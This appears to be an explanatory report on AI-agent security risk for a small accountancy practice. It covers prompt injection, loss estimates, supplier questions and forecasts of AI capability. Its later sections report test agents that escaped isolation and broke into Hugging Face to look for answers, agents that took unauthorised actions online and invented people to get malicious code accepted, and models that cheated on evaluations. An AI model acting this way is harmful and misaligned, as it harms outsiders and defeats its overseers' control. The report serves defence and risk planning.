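Suppose the practice has 200 clients, and its software can limit each search to the client who wrote in. The plan changes what an attacker could reach as follows:

| What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's PDF contains hidden instructions | The agent can send any of 200 clients' papers, including payroll, to any address | The agent can put one client's current papers into a draft, which a person must send |
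| A fraudster sends false bank details | A draft payment can contain the fraudster's account number | The agent may give wrong advice, but it can't change the payee record or prepare a payment |
| A thief steals the agent's access tokens | The thief can read the mailbox and all client files, send mail and edit draft payments | The thief can read the mailbox and all clients' current-year papers, and alter drafts |
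| A thief steals the API key | The bill has no fixed limit | The bill stops at about £450 a month |
| The agent misbehaves | Nobody knows how long it takes to stop | A partner has stopped it in a test |

The plan helps least against stolen tokens. The agent's software limits searches to one client, so that limit doesn't apply to a thief who uses the tokens directly. The mailbox is the largest remaining exposure, because clients email payroll files to it. The practice could give clients a secure upload page and move older mail to an archive that the agent's account can't open.

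If the software can't limit searches by client, an injection could still put any client's current papers into a draft. The practice would then have to rely on the person checking the draft to catch this, or switch off file search and let staff look things up themselves.

### When people stop reading what they approve

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Neither the six agencies nor the Cyber Readiness Institute discusses this *approval fatigue*, although both rely heavily on human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* mentions a related problem, that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

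Suppose the practice's agent writes 40 replies a day and one in 1,000 contains something an attacker planted. The person checking them would see one bad draft about every 25 working days. Checking each reply for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, and the checker would probably stop reading carefully by the third week.

The practice can ask for fewer approvals so that each one gets more attention. If 28 of the 40 replies only confirm that a document has arrived, ordinary software could send a fixed message to the person who wrote in, without using the model. The reviewer could then spend a minute and a half on each of the other 12 and still take slightly less time in total. Software can also check that the recipient's address matches the client's record and that any attachment comes from the same client's folder. The reviewer then only has to judge whether the answer makes sense.

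### Questions for the supplier

The practice buys its agent from a software company, so it needs answers from that company more than from the model's provider. The questions below draw on the Cyber Readiness Institute's list, Heaton's four questions for buyers and the Australian guide.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model do you use, and who else handles our data? | Named companies, and notice before any of them changes |
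| Does anyone train models on our data? | "No", in the contract and not only in a setting |
| Does the agent have its own account? | Yes, with permissions that the customer can remove one by one |
| Which actions can we require a person to approve? | A list, enforced by software outside the model, with a screen that shows the real recipient or account number |
| What can the agent connect to? | One of the four network levels, the approved list, and how the product handles links and images |
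| How do you test against prompt injection? | Who tested it, with how many attempts, whether attackers adapted to the defences, and what limits the damage when an attack works |
| What do you log, and can we see it? | Every tool call and document retrieved, how long the records last, and how to export them |
| How do we stop the agent and clear its memory? | Steps that the customer can take alone, including deleting a single memory |
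| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | A fixed number of hours, in the contract |
| What happens to our data if we leave? | Return or deletion by a stated date |

The supplier's answer about prompt injection is probably the most informative. Injections have often succeeded against good models, so a supplier that claims to block every attack either hasn't tested seriously or isn't being frank. A supplier deserves more trust if it admits that some attacks will work and explains what they could reach.

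The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends choosing a supplier with a SOC 2 Type II report, which it calls the "gold standard". In a SOC 2 review, an outside auditor examines a company's security controls, and a Type II review also tests whether those controls worked over a period of time. The report is good evidence that the supplier manages passwords, access and backups well, and so protects customers' tokens, but much weaker evidence that the agent resists prompt injection. The practice should also check that the review covered the agent.

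A large supplier may not answer a ten-person firm's questions individually, and the firm has little bargaining power beyond refusing to connect the product. The firm can look for the answers in the supplier's published security pages and contract terms. If it can't find out what the agent connects to or how to stop it, it should leave the agent disconnected from client files.

### What a small firm can set up, buy or only ask about

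The practice can configure most of the plan itself with the IT consultant's help. The separate account, folder permissions, payee rule, spending cap and basic logs mostly use features of software the practice already pays for, though the account may need an extra licence.

A small firm has to buy some protections as part of a product. These include searches limited to one client, approval steps enforced outside the model, limits on recipients, a list of approved destinations and filters that screen for prompt injections. The firm should give limits on access and sending priority over filters, because those limits have held up better in tests. If two products do the same work, the one with these limits is worth a higher price.

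A firm of this size can't inspect the model's training data, hire people to attack its agent for weeks or watch its logs around the clock. It could run a small model on its own computer to reach the NCSC's level 4, but it would then have to maintain the model and might get worse answers. The practice should not use an agent for jobs that would be safe only with these measures, such as releasing payments without a person involved.

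## Can a firm put a number on its present risk?

A partner at the accountancy practice might ask whether the 16-hour plan is worth the trouble. One way to decide is to compare its cost with the *expected annual loss*, the average amount the practice would lose per year over a very long run of similar years:

expected annual loss = frequency × average severity

Frequency is the number of successful attacks per year, and severity is the cost of each one. The practice can do this calculation on one page, but it has to guess most of the inputs, and the result depends heavily on those guesses.

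### A low, middle and high case

The table applies the formula to the risk of the Harlow Timber fraud before the practice makes any of the plan's changes. Multiplying the first three rows gives the frequency. The losses per fraud are the amounts the practice bore in the three outcomes of the earlier insurance example.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption: false bank notices that reach the agent each year | 1 | 2 | 5 |
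| Assumption: chance that the agent recommends the false account | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Assumption: chance that a partner pays without catching it | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Assumption: average loss per fraud | £11,000 | £16,000 | £61,000 |
| Result: frauds per year | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Result: expected annual loss | £55 | £640 | £61,000 |

The high result is more than 1,000 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of eight. The high case combines four pessimistic guesses, which are unlikely to all be right.

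Risk analysts often estimate losses with *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which software picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a leading method of this kind, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses cyber risk as an expected financial loss per year.

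Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and varies independently of the others. The 90% range for the expected loss then narrows from over 1,000-fold to about 34-fold. The real range is probably wider, because a skilled fraudster would both send more convincing notices and ask for more money.

The middle case's 4% is close to DSIT's estimate that 3% of UK businesses suffered a fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Few of those frauds can have involved an AI agent, so the match shows only that the assumption isn't absurd. The assumed losses look high by comparison. Among businesses whose fraud cost them anything, the median cost was £500, and only 10% of cases cost £15,000 or more. But an accountancy practice handles larger payments than many small firms, which is a reason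 to keep the higher figures.

### Why the average is not enough

In the middle case, the practice's expected annual loss is £640, but it would lose nothing in most years and £16,000 in about one year out of 25. Overspending on the model by £640 every year would have the same expected annual loss but would only be a nuisance. The practice therefore also needs to know its worst case and whether it could survive it.

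The partners can work out the worst case from what the agent has access to, without estimating any probability. Suppose the largest payment they release for a client is £250,000, and their professional liability policy excludes any use of AI. If they lost a payment of that size once in 1,000 years, the expected annual loss would be only £250, but that one loss could put the firm out of business.

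A range and a worst case can be enough to make a decision, even if the partners don't know which case is right. If phoning to confirm each new or changed account takes four hours a year at £50 an hour, the calls cost £200. In the low case, that is more than the £55 they could save. In the middle case, the calls pay for themselves if they prevent about a third of the frauds, and in the high case they are clearly worth making. The calls also protect the £250,000 payment, so a firm that couldn't absorb that loss should make them even in the low case.

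### What two years without an incident prove

The practice might argue that it has used its agent for 24 months and nothing has happened. Suppose the probability of an incident is the same every month, *p*, and the months are independent. The chance of 24 clean months is then (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

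Two years without an incident therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a monthly probability above about 12%. At 12% a month, the practice would have a 78% chance of at least one incident within a year. The true risk may be far lower, but this record is too short to show it. The practice would need about 73 years without an incident to lower the upper bound to the middle case's 4% a year.

The assumption of a constant probability is also doubtful. If the practice connected its mailbox to the agent in month 20, only the four months since then are evidence about the present system, and the upper bound rises to 53% a month. A new model from the provider could also make the earlier months less relevant.

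The calculation also assumes that the practice would notice every incident. If it would notice only half, the bound doubles to about 23% a month. If it would notice only one in ten, 24 quiet months can't rule out even an incident every month at this confidence level, because the practice would still have an 8% chance of noticing none. Such poor detection is plausible, since an agent that sends out a payroll file using its normal permissions leaves a normal-looking log.

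If 1,000 similar practices pooled their records and each had 24 months with no recorded incidents, the upper bound would fall to about 0.15% a year, provided that they would have noticed any incidents and that their risks were independent. But firms rarely share such records, and firms that use the same model don't have independent risks.

### Why an attack success rate is not an annual probability

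A firm can't get the missing frequency from a published attack success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often something triggers a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain then completes, and the resulting harm. An attack success rate covers only part of that probability.

Suppose 2% of injections succeed against the practice's agent, and staff catch half of those before any harm follows. The practice's chance of suffering at least one harmful attack in a year is then about 2% if it faces two independent attempts, and about 87% if it faces 200. A test of the model can't show how many attempts the practice will face.

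The success rate also depends on the attacker's skill, and the harm depends on the agent's permissions. Once the practice has removed the agent's ability to send mail, an injection that would count as a success in a test may only produce a strange draft that someone deletes. If the provider updates the model a week after the test, the result applies to a model the practice no longer uses.

### What the available records count

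To estimate the frequency of successful attacks, a firm needs to know how many have occurred and how many firms could have suffered one. The second number is usually missing.

**Incident databases** mostly collect published cases. They don't record how many firms use AI agents, which is needed to calculate how often incidents happen. Twenty incidents would be far more worrying among 1,000 such firms than among a million. Entries can also be unreliable, such as the OECD's on ZombieAgent.

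Official counts have similar gaps. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 of these, and 80 were nationally significant. But according to DSIT, only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation.

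Vulnerability records describe weaknesses in products. The most widely used severity score, CVSS, largely leaves out how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness in a particular setting. The EchoLeak vulnerability, for example, scored 9.3 out of 10 but has no known victims.

**Surveys** can count firms that had no breach as well as those that did. DSIT surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, which is much better evidence than a count of news stories. But the survey covers only breaches that firms detected, and badly hit firms may be less willing to take part. DSIT calls the costs "perceived" because many organisations don't track what an incident costs them. The cyber crime questions cover attacks such as ransomware, phishing and unauthorised access, but have no separate category for attacks on AI agents, so the Harlow Timber case would probably appear as ordinary fraud.

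Figures for AI-related crime complaints can mislead a firm that is assessing the risk to its own AI. The FBI counted 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), but these were mainly scams in which criminals used AI to deceive people, for instance by cloning a voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that the FBI thinks the total may be too low. None of the ten most costly types of crime listed for 2025 by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is an attack on a firm's AI. If a fraudster stole money by misleading an AI agent through email, the loss might well count towards the $3 billion for business email compromise.

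**Insurance claims** should be the best source of data, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold and checks the losses it pays for. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that don't mention AI. An insurer may therefore pay a claim without recording that an agent was involved. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in a market for separate AI policies, but several of his co-authors come from ordinary insurers.

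Researchers have had to use other losses instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 31 public events, including the $575 million settlement over Equifax's 2017 data breach, to check that its assumed losses are about the right size. These events aren't AI-agent insurance claims, and the paper doesn't use them to estimate frequency. Famous losses like Equifax's are also a poor guide to what a ten-person practice would lose.

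### How one assumption changes a global total

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year. Such estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. According to the paper, security vendors may publish inflated figures because large numbers attract publicity.

One of its own calculations shows how much can depend on a single assumption. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, and the world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the US economy. If victims report only one crime in ten, the global total is

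$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

If they report nine in ten, it is only about $70 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of victims, which avoid this problem, and estimate about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the data are too poor to directly detect an increase in cybercrime damage caused by AI. Losses from attacks on firms' own AI systems are presumably a small part of the total and would be even harder to detect.

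### Two totals to reject

The claim that prompt injection cost the world $2.3 billion in 2025 has no traceable primary source. Articles about prompt injection often repeat it and credit the security company Recorded Future, but they give no method that readers could check. Recorded Future (2026) does warn that attackers can manipulate agents into carrying out malicious actions, but that warning doesn't measure losses.

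The figure is also hard to believe because it would take about 49,000 losses the size of Freysa's $47,000 to reach it, and very few losses from prompt injection have become public. Many others could have gone unnoticed, but nobody can add those up.

In a blog post, the software company TechAhead gives a different total, claiming that attackers used a zero-click flaw in Microsoft Copilot to cause $200 million of damage in 160 reported incidents. The description fits EchoLeak, but that flaw has no known victims. A firm should leave both totals out of its calculations.

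### When many firms lose money at once

If a thousand other firms suffer an attack on the same day as the practice, the practice's own expected loss may not change at all, but its insurer's position is very different. Suppose an insurer covers *N* firms. The loss at each one has the same standard deviation, σ, a measure of how far losses typically stray from the average. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss is

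σ × √(*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ])

With independent losses, ρ is zero and this becomes σ√*N*. The correlation therefore multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). For 1,000 firms and a correlation of only 0.05, that is

√(1 + 999 × 0.05) = √50.95 ≈ 7.1

If σ is £10,000, the standard deviation of the total rises from about £316,000 to £2.26 million, although the average total stays the same. As the insurer sells more policies, the uncertainty per customer shrinks towards zero if losses are independent, but never falls below about 22% of σ if their correlation is 0.05. The 0.05 is an assumption, and an insurer with few past claims can't measure the real value.

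Some correlation is likely, since over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that individual firms can't see how far they share a dependency. The practice might rent the same model that its software supplier, its bank and half its clients rely on. Changing supplier may not remove the shared dependency, because two vendors' services may use the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes.

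Even using different models may give less protection than a firm would expect. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Whether this happens in other fields is unknown, but the result is consistent with Gray Swan's competition, where injections that worked on one company's model often also worked on another's.

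Firms that share a model won't necessarily suffer equal losses, however. A prompt injection that works on every copy of the model would do little harm at a firm whose agent can only write drafts. A widespread attack could hurt the practice in other ways, for instance if it can't reach its supplier by phone or find an available investigator.

### Quantitative models and annual reports

Researchers are trying to replace such guesses with better estimates, but they have made more progress on the cost of a loss than on its probability. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) says that estimates of probability are still largely qualitative in both research and industry.

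*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts. It presents nine models of attacks in which criminals use AI. It doesn't model attacks on AI that a firm has deployed, so its results can't be applied directly to the risks of deploying third-party AI. But it breaks risk down in a similar way, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage.

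Nine security experts made estimates for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The number of attempts per year is probably the weakest input in the practice's own calculation too. Murray and colleagues also had LLMs act as experts. The LLMs' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, so a partner who asks a chatbot to fill in the table will probably get ranges that are too narrow.

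The nine models are useful for showing where experts disagree and which defences might matter most, but Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use security test results as a partial substitute for claims data when setting prices. This could lower premiums for firms with safer agents before many claims exist. Insurers would still have to estimate how many attacks a customer will face and what a successful one would cost.

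Large companies' annual reports contain little that a small firm could use instead. US listed companies must describe their main risks in a yearly filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 of these filings and found that more than 43% of firms now mention AI risks. Legal and competitive risks come up most often, but AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud are also common. Many of the descriptions are so vague that they could appear in almost any company's report.

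If the practice's software supplier is a listed company, its 10-K may still be worth a quick look for past security incidents or which model provider it depends on. The absence of a warning would mean little, and the practice can't get a number for its table from a general statement that AI "may" increase security risks.

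## Why does growing AI capability make the risk harder to forecast?

Even if the accountancy practice had good figures for this year's risk, they would soon go out of date, because AI models gain new abilities within months. Better models help both attackers and defenders, and make firms more willing to let agents do more. They can also cause harm without an attack. Nobody knows how these effects combine to change a firm's losses, and even the timing of a particular new ability is hard to predict.

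### Four changes with different effects

Attackers are getting better tools. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would help a wider range of attackers break into systems in the years to 2027.

Defenders are getting better tools too. In the pilot of DROMOS, a UK government project, advanced models found hundreds of potential flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. But techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports the NCSC's view that well-resourced organisations will benefit most, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets.

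Dave Chismon argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker's problems are largely technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a certain flaw, but a defender also has to keep the business running. A security agent that blocks a suspicious login on 31 January may lock a partner out on the day UK tax returns are due.

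Firms are giving agents more authority. When a model makes fewer mistakes, they have a reason to stop checking its work, so a rare failure can do more damage. An agent may also cause harm without any attacker, by pursuing its task in a way that nobody authorised.

The Harlow Timber fraud shows how the first three changes can combine. The first row below is the middle case from the practice's earlier estimate, with an average loss of £16,000 per fraud. The other rows add invented changes one at a time.

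| Change | False notices per year | Agent recommends the false account | Payment goes through | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20% | 10% | £640 |
| Attackers send eight times as many notices | 16 | 20% | 10% | £5,120 |
| A better agent also falls for a quarter as many | 16 | 5% | 10% | £1,280 |
| The partners also let the agent pay without approval | 16 | 5% | 100% | £12,800 |

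In the last row, the agent is four times harder to fool than at the start, but the practice's expected loss is 20 times higher. Losses that the agent causes without an attacker would add to this.

The practice would need real numbers in place of the invented ones to forecast its losses, but nobody has measured how much a given gain on a capability test changes how many attacks occur, how often they succeed or how much a firm trusts its agent. These changes also affect each other. The partners might drop their approval step because the agent had improved, and attackers might turn to other firms or other tricks if the agent resisted their attacks.

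Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that cyber security is a contest and not a static risk. In a June 2026 speech reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*, he said that the language of risk encourages firms to look for a point where they have the problem under control. A firm can still estimate risk in a contest, but last year's losses reflect what attackers and defenders could do then, so they may not predict future losses as those capabilities change.

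### What a predictable training loss leaves out

AI companies can very accurately forecast a new model's *training loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69.

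Training loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as companies use more computing power. A common form of the curve is

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *C* is the amount of computation, *c* is a floor that the loss can't go below however much computation is used, and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of smaller models. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

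An accurate forecast of a model's average loss is little help in predicting any one skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from text about exploiting software flaws, and that a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 1. The model now gives the right token a 37% chance instead of 5%, which may be a big step towards writing working exploits. But this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00002, which is too small to notice.

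Much of a model's ability also comes from later training, its tools and how long it is allowed to work on a task, none of which the training loss curve covers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, testing current models does little to help predict which ones later models will have.

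In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), however, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these sudden jumps usually come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is exactly right. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

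The arithmetic behind their argument also applies to a cyber attack with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. A researcher who counts only finished attacks therefore sees almost no progress and then a jump, even if the success rate per step improves steadily.

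If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters can see a jump coming by measuring the right thing. But a victim's losses can still arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly, because a thief may get nothing after completing 31 of 32 steps and everything after completing the last one.

Later research supports parts of both positions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve that they could predict from weaker models. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

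*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that a model's multiple-choice score depends on the probability it gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. The score is therefore hard to predict even when the model steadily becomes more confident in the right answer.

The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a prediction. Researchers can often find a measure that shows smooth improvement in an ability they already know to look for. A firm that wants to forecast its losses has the harder task of predicting which abilities attackers will use and how good a model must be at each before an attack is profitable.

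### Cyber abilities have outrun two estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how fast models' hacking skills are growing. It uses a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

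In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over two years by a factor of 2^(24/*d*), so small changes in *d* matter a good deal:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth over two years |
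|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimate of November 2025 | 8-fold |
| 5.0 months | February 2026 data, leaving out the model that shortens the doubling time most | About 28-fold |
| 4.7 months | Estimate of February 2026 | About 34-fold |
| 4.1 months | February 2026 data, leaving out the model that lengthens the doubling time most | About 58-fold |

A horizon that starts at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to about two hours after two years under the first estimate, and to about nine hours under the February estimate. AISI's six longest tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt in tests that AISI published in May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release. Six tasks are too few to give an exact horizon, but a planner who relied on either trend would probably have expected this ability much later.

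AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

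Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. But even one success shows that the model can complete the attack. AISI got these results from a later version of a model it had already tested, so a firm that watches only for new product names could miss such a change.

### What the cyber tests can't measure

AISI's figures don't measure how well a model would attack a real, defended company. The ranges simulate small networks that nobody is defending, and the agent starts with access to the network. A model might do much worse against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

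The tests also understate some abilities. To keep results comparable over time, AISI lets a model use only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and performance would probably still improve with more. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens than either limit allows.

The token limit affects how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their capability more than that of older models. In a later study, AISI found that raising such limits changes the apparent rate of improvement among the most advanced models. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts that wouldn't work elsewhere.

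As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time, but it did list a newer estimate of how quickly such abilities spread. Criminals can download *open-weight* models and run them without a provider's filters. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays that small, a firm has perhaps half a year between the first report of a new attack capability and its wide availability.

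The tests also mainly cover skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites, which is a further problem for the practice. These skills matter if a thief attacks the practice's software supplier to steal the tokens of the supplier's customers. But the Harlow Timber fraud needs only a convincing letter, which models could write years ago. A 34-fold increase in the cyber horizon might therefore change the risk of token theft a great deal but hardly affect the risk of this kind of fraud.

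### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 two organisations found that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders without being told to. The first was OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

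The incident happened under unusual conditions. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky cyber activity. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype the company never meant to release. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

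The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. A forecaster who assumed the agents were pursuing a high score, and knew how OpenAI calculated it, would have seen no reason for them to attack Hugging Face.

Warnings did not lead to action in time. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs like this. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to its investigation on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

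AISI discovered the second case on 28 July, while testing seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most seriously, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

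These conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber filters. An error in some instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, although agents in other runs broke those limits even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI is unsure how far they understood that their actions were real.

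Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The practice can't use 21% as the chance that its own agent will misbehave. Even within the test, the runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Anthropic has described four more incidents, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A later search of Anthropic's test records found no other cases as severe.

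### What the incidents mean for an ordinary firm

AI products normally come with safeguards that these tests lacked. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. However, OpenAI measured this effect itself, on one test. A firm that uses the same model through an API may not get the full benefit, because its supplier writes the system prompt and surrounding software.

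The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the accountancy practice's agent will attack anyone, but better evidence that a capable agent may look for another way when its task is blocked. Suppose a client asks for a missing invoice the day before a tax deadline, and the agent can't find it. Without any attack on the practice, a persistent agent might use its existing access to search other clients' folders, or to email the supplier and reveal that the client's return is running late.

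Agents may also accept instructions from each other. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because its next step seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted an approval. If the practice's clients start using agents to write their email, the practice's agent will receive requests from theirs and may treat a confident message as permission.

A newer AI model can do better than earlier ones on one kind of failure and worse on another, at least in tests. In simulations that AISI described in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in OpenAI's prompt injection tests, it was much harder to hijack than its predecessor.

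Harm is particularly hard to forecast when there is no attacker. With fraud, the practice can at least ask how many fraudsters there are and how often they write. Without an attacker, it would need to know how often its agent meets a blocked task, how hard the agent tries to complete it, and which routes the agent's permissions leave open. All three can change with an update.

### Why the outlook may be less uncertain than it seems

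The uncertainty is easy to exaggerate, because average capability across many tasks has grown fairly smoothly even though individual skills have surprised people. In AISI's data up to February 2026, leaving out any single model hardly changed the doubling time. AISI also used results from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which is close to its own 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Forecasts that models will be considerably better at a task next year have been reliable, and they are enough for many of a firm's plans.

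According to ITPro, the NCSC's 2026 review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations still started through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote-access services. techUK adds that the NCSC saw criminals and states use AI in real attacks, but never for a fundamentally new kind of attack. AI mainly made old methods faster and cheaper. Closing the four routes is therefore a sensible use of a firm's money under almost any forecast.

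Losses have not simply risen with capability, either. The NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, down from the 204 that Infosecurity Magazine reported from its 2025 review. The number of incidents that needed its support fell from 429 to 337, even though models became much better at hacking over the same period. Better defences, luck or a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could each explain part of the fall.

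The government's survey of businesses also shows mixed trends. According to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*, 43% had a breach or attack, roughly the same as the year before. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, while the share reporting that an attack had cost them revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%. A forecaster would expect losses to fall if they extended the ransomware trend, but to rise if they extended the trend in lost revenue or share value.

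These are good reasons not to assume that losses will double every few months, but they give less support for expecting calm, because all the figures describe the past and the most capable models had been available for only part of that time. Horne himself sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of incidents, as quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. The 88% figure comes from large organisations and covers attacks of every kind, so it can't show how attacks on small firms' AI agents usually begin.

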